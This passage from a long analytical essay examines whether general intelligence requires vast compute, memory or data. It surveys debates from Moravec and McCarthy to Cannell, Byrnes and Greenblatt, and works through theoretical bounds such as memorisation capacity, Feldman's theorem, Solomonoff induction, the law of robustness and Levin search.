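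John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied that same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. This contradicts the any-method claim even at a very low threshold, since the PDP-10's main memory held a little over a megabyte. Yet he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. The two men therefore agreed that small minds are possible, and McCarthy partly agreed that people would build large ones first.

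McCarthy's best objection is that if brute force could solve vision, somebody should have been able to demonstrate it slowly. If fully processing an image takes a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 can do it in just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his research, and a newer model would need only about nine hours. McCarthy also called the claim that most AI problems have known brute-force solutions "simply false". Moravec kept both that claim and his concession about smaller minds in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978).

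McCarthy's objection works for an existing program but less well for a system that has to learn, because learning from a million images at two days each would take about 5,000 years. Moravec's estimates also leave out learning, which made his threshold far too low for the methods that later succeeded. A million PDP-10s, each running about a million instructions a second, would need roughly 10,000 years to train GPT-3, counting one instruction as one FLOP. McCarthy was probably right that the ideas of 1976 were inadequate, since the transformer was still four decades away. His other opinion remains untested, because no one has written a generally intelligent program for a computer of that size or proved that none can exist.

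### Stored knowledge

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum thought the scarce resource was knowledge. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and Lenat led Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in computer-usable form. Their *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991) starts from the premise that a system performs well mainly because of the specific things it knows, and much less because of how cleverly it reasons. A program that reasons from general principles alone has too many possibilities to search, and knowledge rules most of them out. They also held that a problem solver in an unexpected situation has to fall back on general knowledge or on analogies with distant subjects, and that expert systems failed just outside their specialities because they had neither.

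Lenat and Feigenbaum describe several knowledge thresholds for each task. A system needs a minimum of knowledge even to formulate the problem, a good deal more to match a competent practitioner, and more again to handle rare cases, after which extra knowledge seldom helps. Because general intelligence covers many tasks, it requires a large store of knowledge. The argument does not depend on the system's architecture, so it implies that any method would need this much knowledge.

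The claim that general intelligence needs a great deal of knowledge could apply to the finished system or to the system at the start. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that people learn at the edge of what they already know, and inferred that somebody would have to enter a great deal by hand before a program could learn efficiently from reading. Language models are strong evidence against that inference, because they acquired broad knowledge from text without anybody encoding common sense first. The weaker version, that a generally intelligent system must end up with a great deal of knowledge, has held up better, and GPT-3's 350 gigabytes of parameters are at least consistent with it. But like Sutton's remark about the complexity of minds, it doesn't rule out a short program that learns what it needs.

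Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, answered Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He complained that they went straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to a detailed plan for encoding it, skipping the theory in between, such as how a symbol comes to be about something and how its meaning depends on the situation in which someone uses it. He didn't believe that a collection of explicit sentences, however large, would amount to intelligence.

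Smith disputes that stored knowledge is sufficient for general intelligence. He could be entirely right, and general intelligence might still need a huge store of knowledge in some form other than sentences. His emphasis on context weakens the case for a huge store a little, because an agent that can look at its surroundings or ask someone doesn't have to store everything it uses. The claim that intelligence needs a huge store also lacks a figure for its size, and Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument works equally well for a few megabytes or a few petabytes.

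### Energy and the thermodynamic step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has long argued that a mind could run on far less computation than a brain. Jake Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neural networks and graphics chips, replied at length in two essays. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, quotes the passage he objects to most. In it, Yudkowsky says that the brain has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can fire again, which makes its computation about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature. He also expects the brain's software for general intelligence to be less than 1 per cent efficient, because it is much younger than the neuron and evolution has had less time to improve it.

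The thermodynamic limit is Landauer's. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k·T·ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1976, counting one bit per neuron per millisecond, and found the brain to be only about a hundred-millionth as efficient as physics allows.

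*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 operations a second at its synapses, the connections between neurons, on 10 watts, or 10^-13 joules per operation. A machine a million times more efficient would have 10^-19 joules per operation, enough to erase about 35 bits at Landauer's minimum. The dispute is therefore over how many bits a synaptic operation has to erase, or what else it needs energy for. If 35 bits are enough, Yudkowsky's millionfold gap is real. Cannell says they aren't nearly enough, because a synapse multiplies and adds analogue quantities, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a switch. He adds that a reliable device has to use more than the minimum energy, and that moving signals takes energy too. A writer called DaemonicSigil answered that the brain is not close to the limits.

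Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which never erases any, could in principle go below it. Cannell accepts that the brain is very far from what such a machine might achieve. But he expects reversible machines to be too large, slow or fragile to matter, and he thinks the brain is close to the best that practical, irreversible hardware can do.

Even if Cannell is right about all of this, he has shown only that each operation takes a minimum amount of energy. A minimum for minds would also require a minimum number of operations, which thermodynamics doesn't set. An algorithm that did the same thinking in a millionth of the operations would break no physical law. Yudkowsky argues that such savings exist. A chip can perform a billion steps in sequence each second and a neuron only about a hundred, and some tasks that take enormous numbers of parallel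 operations need few when done in sequence. Cannell replies that a chip with nearly 100 billion transistors wastes almost all of them when it executes one instruction at a time. But his point is about using hardware well and Yudkowsky's is about the total number of operations, so both could be correct.

Cannell therefore also needs an argument about software, and he gives two. The first is close to the any-method claim. He says that an agent has to predict the results of its actions to steer the future, and that learning to do this from observations takes a lot of computation. He holds that such learning always approximates Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to the shorter ones. He asserts that the learning takes this much computation but doesn't prove it. His second argument is that evolution spent hundreds of millions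 of years on neural circuits and reached similar solutions in several separate lineages, and human researchers have now arrived at the same ones, so a design that is better by many orders of magnitude would have to be in some isolated region that all of them missed.

That supports the claim about foreseeable methods better than the claim about any method. McCarthy's remark to Moravec that evolution could not produce every possible design applies here too. Moravec also took the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, birds and mammals as a sign that intelligence is fairly easy to build. He still thought that vastly smaller minds were probably possible.

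Cannell does give a threshold for compute. He puts the brain's throughput at 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, depending on how one converts synapses to FLOP, and a human upbringing at about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. He raises this to between 10^24 and 10^26 for current chips, which do arithmetic much faster than they fetch stored numbers from memory. He thinks the data requirement is far more flexible, since the same compute could train either a brain-sized network on one lifetime of data or a network a hundred times smaller on far more. A person takes in perhaps 10 billion tokens' worth of experience in a lifetime, and he guesses that GPT-4 trained on a thousand times as much.

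If the brain learns general intelligence with 10^24 FLOP, that shows only that the minimum is at most 10^24 FLOP, and it could be much lower. Cannell's estimate also looks too low for transformers. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is inside Cannell's range, and scored 27 per cent on the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Cannell, who called GPT-4 a proto-AGI, can reply that its training made far fewer memory accesses than a brain does, but in that case FLOP may be the wrong unit for the threshold.

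The two also disagree about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that overtook human Go players after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky takes it as evidence of how efficient machine learning can be. Cannell replies that it was fast but not efficient, since it used 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than any expert plays in a lifetime. He also argues that Go is so simple that a small network can predict it perfectly, which makes AlphaZero a poor guide to the resources general intelligence would need.

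Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked under Cannell's first essay why any of this mattered, since a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. He was questioning whether minds' need for great resources would keep anyone safe, and a reader can agree with him and still think that minds need them. Yudkowsky denies both that a mind needs as many resources as the brain uses and that such a requirement would keep anyone safe. But in Cannell's account of Yudkowsky's view, an AI that rewrites its own code finds most of the ways to use fewer resources, so the view commits him to a weaker claim about what human researchers could achieve.

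### A simple core that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, gives a much lower threshold than Cannell. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and make up for with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. He doesn't expect them ever to match what people can do, such as founding and growing a company without help. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he thinks runs a nearly uniform learning algorithm that a small genome can specify. He also expects a new kind of learner to have its own scaling curve, as the LSTM does.

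Byrnes expects this learner to need 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. If GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP is the baseline, the learner would need about 2 × 10^22, a fifteenth of what GPT-3 used and a fiftieth of MIRI's proposed cap. A chip that does 10^15 FLOP a second would finish in about eight months, and ten of them in a little over three weeks. Byrnes concludes that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such a system, and that a government would gain little by monitoring every large data centre.

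Byrnes doesn't defend the figure in the essay, and says it rests largely on his opinions about what the brain is computing. One commenter objected that a brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which at one byte each would take up 100 terabytes, far more than the gaming card Byrnes has in mind could hold. The objection assumes that a synapse corresponds to a parameter, and nobody knows whether it does. Some people ask why nobody has found this core already. Byrnes replies that mathematicians have long failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the proof might still be short. He guesses that the core will be found in 5 to 25 years, so he denies the foreseeable-methods claim for periods of about that length.

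Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply. He allows that general intelligence may not always need a data centre, and discusses a future in which somebody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. But he expects people to have a poor version of any new method before a good one, perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than a brain. By Cannell's estimate of the compute used in a lifetime's learning, training the poor version would take 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. Well-funded laboratories would still build it because it would be useful, especially in combination with language models. Greenblatt expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card is enough. He put the chance that a team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within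 two weeks, ahead of any larger group, at about 3 per cent.

He also distinguishes simplicity from needing few resources. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, he says, but it still took years of research to get from that core to present systems. The transformer's training procedure is a short program that uses a vast amount of compute, and a simple core of intelligence could also need a vast amount. So Byrnes needs separate evidence for his compute figure, and it has to come from the brain.

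Another commenter argued that because evolution proceeds by small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared. The commenter suggested that there might be twenty such parts, and that researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that is extremely expensive to run. A third commenter objected that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the engine gradually.

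Byrnes accepts that early versions of the new method will work badly, but he thinks hardly anyone will notice them because language models will already do everything these versions can. By the time the new method does something impressive that language models can't, he expects it to be at most 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence. So the disagreement is largely about whether a half-finished method would be better than language models at anything people want.

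The history of the transformer partly supports both sides. Its first version took very little compute to train, as Byrnes expects of a new method. But that version was a translation system, and few people outside the field paid attention until developers scaled it up to GPT-3. Byrnes uses Go as an analogy, and Greenblatt estimates that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best one. Computers took many years to cross the human range in both Go and chess.

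Greenblatt therefore disagrees with Byrnes about the foreseeable-methods claim but hardly at all about the any-method claim. One participant in the discussion explicitly combined these positions: he expected the first general system to use a great deal of compute even if people eventually learned to train one with 10^18 FLOP or less.

### Efficient learners and new paradigms

Critics of scaling often cite François Chollet, whose measure of intelligence rewards a system for turning little experience into new skill. In a talk reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. He thinks that falling computing costs drove the progress of the 2010s and led people to confuse memorised skill with intelligence. His evidence included his own ARC puzzles, where scores barely rose as models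 grew but rose sharply once systems began to adapt to each puzzle while working on it.

Chollet denies that scale is sufficient. His own plan for AGI leaves it less clear whether scale is necessary. In that plan, a neural network suggests promising partial solutions, and a search program assembles them into a new program for each problem. Without the network, the search would have far too many combinations to try. But the network first has to extract reusable building blocks from "massive datasets" and store them in a growing library. After this resource-intensive preparation, the system would need few resources to learn each new task, but his measure would count the preparation against it. Chollet expects the library to keep improving as the system solves more problems, so the system might become efficient only later. He probably should not be counted as denying either claim.

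Scott Alexander doubts that the need for a new method would change forecasts much. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he grants for the sake of argument that language models will never be AGI, and asks how long the next advance of the same size might take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which a thing that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The chance that the wait exceeds another x years is

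P = t / (t + x)

so the median wait is t, and there is a 25 per cent chance that it will be shorter than t/3. The transformer is nine years old, which gives a median of nine years and a one-in-four chance of a successor within three. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and about five.

This is a rough rule, and the answer depends on which earlier discovery one picks. Alexander argues that it probably overstates the wait, because the number of researchers is growing fast and AI systems may soon join them. He also expects the new method to catch up quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building bigger models, and laboratories now have the computers to do this. If language models stop improving, he thinks developers will try the alternatives they already know about and scaling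 will continue from where it left off.

Even if a new method arrives, as Alexander and Byrnes both predict, Alexander's forecast would be wrong if Byrnes is right about compute, because progress would jump instead of resuming at the old rate. Alexander assumes that laboratories will give the new method all the compute they have. They probably will, whether or not it needs that much. So if the first general system were trained on 10^27 FLOP, S*(foreseeable) would remain almost as uncertain as it is now until somebody tried to train the same design on much less.

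## Limits on stored knowledge and data that bind every learner

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a general intelligence needs a large store of knowledge, but they never said how large. The minimum storage needed for a given collection of unrelated facts is easy to calculate, and it is the same for a transformer, a brain or a program not yet invented.

### Counting bits

Suppose a system has to answer N yes-or-no questions whose answers were set by fair coin flips, so that no answer gives a clue to any other. There are 2^N possible sets of answers. A system with B bits of memory has at most 2^B states, and each state produces one set of answers. If B is smaller than N, some sets of answers have no state that produces them, so a system that always answers correctly needs B ≥ N.

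The argument holds only if the answers are random. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that no such minimum exists for one fixed set of facts, because a designer could build those facts into the model's architecture and leave it with no adjustable parameters. Their theorem is therefore about facts drawn at random. It also covers imperfect recall, and the minimum falls gradually as accuracy falls. A system that is 90 per cent sure of each yes-or-no answer, and right 90 per cent of the time, still needs about 0.53 bits per answer.

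A system can also look up answers in a database or on the internet. This makes the model smaller, but the N bits are still in the database, so the counting argument applies to the model and database together. Consulting an encyclopedia doesn't make a person less intelligent, so anyone who makes the any-method claim about memory has to say whether external storage counts as part of the system's memory.

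For example, 10^10 independent bits of facts take up 1.25 gigabytes, whatever the method. A system also needs at least 1.25 gigabytes of input to learn them.

### How much a transformer can hold

Transformers get close to this minimum. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, most of them with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on strings of random tokens. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. A trained model's probabilities can be used to encode a string, and any saving on the 704 bits is what the model has memorised. With more training strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing 10^10 bits takes about 2.8 billion parameters.

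This is a lower estimate of what the architecture can hold, since gradient descent may not find the best setting of the parameters. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity per parameter only from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

To measure something closer to knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer (about 47.6 bits per person), and described them in short biographies with varied wording. After the models had seen each fact 1,000 times, the best held slightly more than 2 bits per parameter and none held more than 2.3. The models could also answer questions about the facts, so they hadn't just memorised the sentences. With only 100 repetitions, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for a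 different family of transformers, in an experiment modelled on that of Morris and colleagues.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 10^10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 2.8 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 5 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 10 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 13 billion |

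At two bytes each, 2.8 billion parameters take up 5.6 gigabytes, about four and a half times the minimum for any method. Allen-Zhu and Li cut their models' parameters to one byte each with no loss, which puts those models at about four times the minimum. So for storing unrelated facts, S*(all) and S*(today) are close. A better method could reduce the storage needed by a factor of four or five, or perhaps 20 if the lowest figure in the table is typical, but not by a factor of a million.

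Real training data contain useless text, which makes transformers store facts less efficiently. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, the capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold, with each useful fact repeated 100 times. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, like a web address showing a page's source, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Today's models may therefore need some of their size to make up for poor data.

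How much a general intelligence has to know is much less certain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain about 20 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is 1.75 gigabytes, or half a per cent of the space GPT-3's parameters take up. But a language model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a larger public database, according to an estimate by Lu and colleagues cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).

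### Rare cases have to be memorised

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows that throwing away individual cases can make a learner less accurate. This is a problem for the argument that a compact mind could suffice because intelligence consists of general rules.

Feldman considers learners that sort things into classes made up of many smaller categories. The class "bird", for instance, covers many species seen from many angles. Most categories are rare, so a sample of n examples contains many categories exactly once. Some of these make up about 1/n of all cases, which is common enough that remembering the label will probably help with later cases. Others are so rare that the label will almost certainly never matter. The learner can't tell from a single example which kind it has, so it has to remember the labels of both to do well.

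Feldman's theorem holds for every learning algorithm. In its simplest form it states that

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a category that appeared once in the sample. Suppose there are 50,000 categories and 50,000 examples, and that the frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common category is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Then τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17 per cent of the examples are one-offs. A learner that guesses among ten classes for these will get nine-tenths of them wrong. Its error is therefore higher by 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, when the lowest possible error is about 15 per cent.

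The theorem assumes that the learner can't work out a one-off's label from the other examples and doesn't know in advance how common each category is. The penalty almost disappears if no category has a frequency near 1/n, because nearly all one-offs then come from categories too rare to matter.

There is some evidence that real image data behave as Feldman describes. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence a model, so it prevents the model from memorising individual labels. In experiments by Papernot and colleagues that Feldman cites, private training lowered the same models' accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later identified the examples that image classifiers had memorised and found that removing them from the training set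 made the classifiers significantly less accurate.

Memorising labels needn't take much memory, though. A table with one of ten labels for each of 50,000 categories takes up about 20 kilobytes.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, found tasks that need far more storage, because the learner has to keep almost all of each one-off example. One is a simplified version of predicting text, in which each category has its own random string of d bits. Each training example gives a category's number and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point. At test time, the learner sees the beginning of one of the strings, cut off at another random point, and has to predict the next bit. A learner that has seen a string only once doesn't know which bit it will have to predict, so it has to keep everything it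 saw. In the full version, some of the bits are wrong, and the learner has to keep those too because it can't tell which they are.

If there are as many equally common categories as examples, about 37 per cent of the examples are the only one from their category, and each of these is on average about d/2 bits long. A nearly optimal learner therefore has to store about 0.37 × n × d/2 bits, whatever the algorithm or type of model. With a million examples (n) and strings of 1,000 bits (d), that is about 1.8 × 10^8 bits, or 23 megabytes.

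This minimum depends on data being scarce. In another of their tasks, the learner has to recognise categories that each fix a few of d yes-or-no features and leave the rest to chance. The learner can't tell from one example which features are fixed, but it can from about log d examples, and it then needs to remember only a handful of the fixed features for each category. The extra examples cut the size of the model from around n·d bits to around n·log(n/ε)·log d, where ε is the extra error allowed. For a million categories, a million features and an extra error of 1 per cent, that is a drop from about 10^12 bits to about 5 × 10^8, ignoring constant factors.

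Results in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also suggest that memorisation is necessary when only one relevant example is available. It is less clear whether any of these results apply to ordinary text. Brown, Bun and colleagues assume that categories are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. They call this a significant simplification for language, but expect a weaker result to hold without it. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how well these theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

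### Solomonoff's bound

Unrelated facts are the hardest to learn because a learner can't compress them. At the other extreme, a single short rule might generate everything the learner sees. Solomonoff induction, which Cannell thinks all learning from observation approximates, covers both cases. It gives every program a weight of 2^(−length), discards the programs whose output doesn't match the data so far, and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote of the rest.

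Suppose that a program K bits long generates the data. It always agrees with the data, so its weight of 2^(−K) always counts. The probability that the predictor assigns to the whole sequence, however long, is therefore at least 2^(−K). This probability is the product of the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on that it gave to each symbol that actually came next. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that 1 − p is never more than −ln p, gives

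(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … ≤ K·ln 2

which is the form of the bound in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). If the program is 1,000 bits long, the total probability that the predictor ever gives to wrong symbols is at most 693, even over an infinite sequence, so it eventually predicts almost perfectly. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar result for sources that are partly random. As *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes it, the Kolmogorov complexity of the true probabilities limits the total squared difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones.

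No learner can do much better than this on every source. If a source prints K coin flips and then repeats them forever, any learner will on average get 0.5K of the first K wrong, not much below the limit of 0.69K.

The bound applies to Gwern's example of learning addition. If a program for addition takes 500 bits, an ideal learner's total error is below 350, however many sums it sees.

But Solomonoff's bound limits only the information a learner needs. It counts the predictor's errors, not the computation each prediction takes. There are 2^1000 programs 1,000 bits long, and some programs never stop running. The predictor is incomputable, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes, so no machine could compute its predictions exactly even with unlimited time. The bound therefore shows that a simple world takes little data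 to learn, but not that learning from so little data is feasible.

The guarantee is also weaker when only part of the data follows a rule. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11, for example, every second bit repeats the one before it, and the other bits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the error on the predictable bits of such sequences shrinks to zero. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) prove that for some patterns it shrinks so slowly that the errors add up without limit. The sum of the squared errors has a limit, but that limit grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, so it is of little practical use for a pattern that takes even a few hundred bits to describe.

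### Fitting noisy data smoothly

A model with n parameters can usually fit n data points exactly, just as n unknowns are usually enough to solve n equations. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting the points smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of dimensions in each point (for an image, the number of pixels). A model is smooth if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Its Lipschitz constant, L, measures this as the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input. If L is large, an unnoticeable change to an image can change the model's answer.

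Their "universal law of robustness" says that if a model with p parameters fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

and so keeping L around 1 takes roughly n × d parameters.

The proof is another counting argument. If the n data points are given random labels, the chance that a given smooth function fits all of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A list of functions therefore has to contain about e^(nd/L²) of them to have a good chance of including one that fits. A model with p parameters is roughly equivalent to a list of e^p functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L². Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough, because the model can store all the data points and their labels and place a small smooth bump on each point.

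The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means roughly that any smooth function has almost the same value on nearly all inputs, as is true of points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The theorem also assumes that the parameters aren't extremely large and that a small change in them has only a small effect on the function. Without these last two conditions, which neural networks with weights of ordinary size meet, one parameter with enough digits could encode an entire dataset.

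Later papers relax some of these assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution of inputs within a bounded region, but their bound of √(n/p) lacks the factor d. They also prove that L must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d) for any function that fits the data, however many parameters it has. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) includes a version of the law for data points that depend on one another, as neighbouring words in a text do.

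The counting step applies beyond neural networks, because it needs only a list of functions fixed before the data are seen. All the programs up to a certain length form such a list, so a program that smoothly fits noisy labels also needs around nd/L² bits. According to Bubeck and Sellke, distilling a large network into a smaller one doesn't avoid the limit either, unless the large network is exponentially large. A learner can avoid it by not fitting the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level would be enough.

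They also compare the law with experiments on real images, a comparison they call highly speculative. For 60,000 handwritten digits, they guess that the images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, so the law predicts between 10^6 and 10^7 parameters. In the experiments, the networks that were both accurate and hard to fool had between 2 × 10^5 and 3 × 10^6 parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they predict 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, about a hundred times as many as in the networks researchers were then training to be robust.

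Large language models, by contrast, train on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't be fitting much of the noise in its data. The law of robustness therefore doesn't set a minimum size for such a model.

### How far these limits reach

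These theorems make the any-method claim true for memory and data, provided the threshold is modest and the target demands a lot of knowledge. Nobody has measured how many independent bits a well-educated adult knows. If Wikipedia and the textbooks are a generous estimate, the minimum memory for a system that meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition could be as high as 1.75 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. People also know things that aren't in books, such as how to ride a bicycle, which could raise the figure by an unknown amount. The minimum could be much lower under Chollet's definition, which gives a system little credit for what it already knows.

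These limits constrain training compute very little. A learner has to read its input at least once, so acquiring 10^10 independent bits takes at least about 10^10 elementary operations, whereas training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments show how much compute gradient descent can use even when the only task is to remember. Training one model on 10 million invented people, with each fact repeated 1,000 times, took 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips eight and a half days. The facts come to about 60 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can copy in about a second, and a short program could then look up any of them. Such a program would understand no English and could learn nothing else, so the comparison doesn't show how little compute a general learner would need to store the same facts. But no counting argument rules out a learner that could store them with little more compute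 than copying takes.

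## Limits on program length and running time

Counting bits gives a modest minimum for memory and almost none for compute. A higher minimum would have to come from the theory of computation, which studies how long programs must be and how many steps they must take. Some of its results apply to every possible learner, and one group of researchers claims to have used it to prove that nobody can train a human-like system on human data with realistic resources.

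### How long a general predictor has to be

Solomonoff's ideal predictor can learn any sequence that a program can generate, but no computer can run it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no predictor a computer can run is both short and nearly as general as Solomonoff's.

Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads the bits of a sequence seen so far and guesses the next one. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

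His proof uses the predictor against itself. Take any predictor p, and write a program that runs p on the bits so far, prints the opposite of p's guess, and repeats. The result is a sequence on which p is always wrong. The program consists of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits. The sequence that defeats p must then have a complexity above n, so

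K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that does what p does, and c is a constant. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits has to be about a million bits long itself. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the other program can print whichever bit p is less likely to guess. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. He extended the result to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will earn one.

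This is a version of the any-method claim, with program length as the resource, but it sets a much harder target than general intelligence. If a computer could simulate a person's brain, the same trick would produce a sequence that the person always got wrong, and nobody would call the person unintelligent for that. Legg's target requires long predictors only because it includes sequences that take an absurdly long time to generate. He proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n bits some program can print in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. That includes any sequence people could compute in practice. To guess the next bit, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, keeps those whose output matches the sequence so far, and copies the next bit from the first of them in a fixed order.

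The short predictor takes too long to run. To make a single guess after 100 bits, it has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. That is more than 10^34 times as many operations as a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

### What it costs to search for a short program

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method for problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as finding the factors of a large number. The method runs every possible program at once, giving a program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. It checks each output as it appears and stops at the first correct answer. According to *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002), Levin search takes at most 2^l × t steps if a program of l bits would solve the problem in t steps, including the check.

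Finding a 100-bit program can therefore take 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) times as long as running it. The table shows the worst-case search time for programs that need 1,000 steps, on a chip that performs 10^15 steps a second.

| Length of the program | Steps to find it, at most | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^21 | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^27 | 38,000 years |
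| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^33 | 40 billion years |

A search of 10^26 steps is guaranteed to find programs of up to 76 bits, which is less than ten characters of text. A thousand times more compute adds only ten bits.

These are upper limits, and the search may find another solution sooner. The choice of programming language matters much more here than for Kolmogorov complexity. If a language with useful built-in commands shortens the program by 30 bits, the limit on the search time falls by a factor of about a billion. Hutter notes that researchers have used Levin search to solve some rather difficult learning problems, despite the huge amount of computation it needs.

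Hutter's own algorithm avoids multiplying the running time by 2^l. It works on what he calls well-defined problems. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains these as problems for which somebody could formally prove that a solution is correct and runs within a limit that is quick to compute. The algorithm does three jobs at once:

- It spends 10 per cent of its time going through every possible proof in order. Whenever a proof shows that some program solves the problem within some time limit, it adds the program and its limit to a list.
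- It spends another 10 per cent working out what those limits come to for the input it has.
- It spends the remaining 80 per cent running whichever program has the lowest limit so far, first for one step, then two, then four, and so on until a program finishes.

For any program that could get onto the list, the total time is at most

5·t(x) + d·(time needed to compute t(x)) + c

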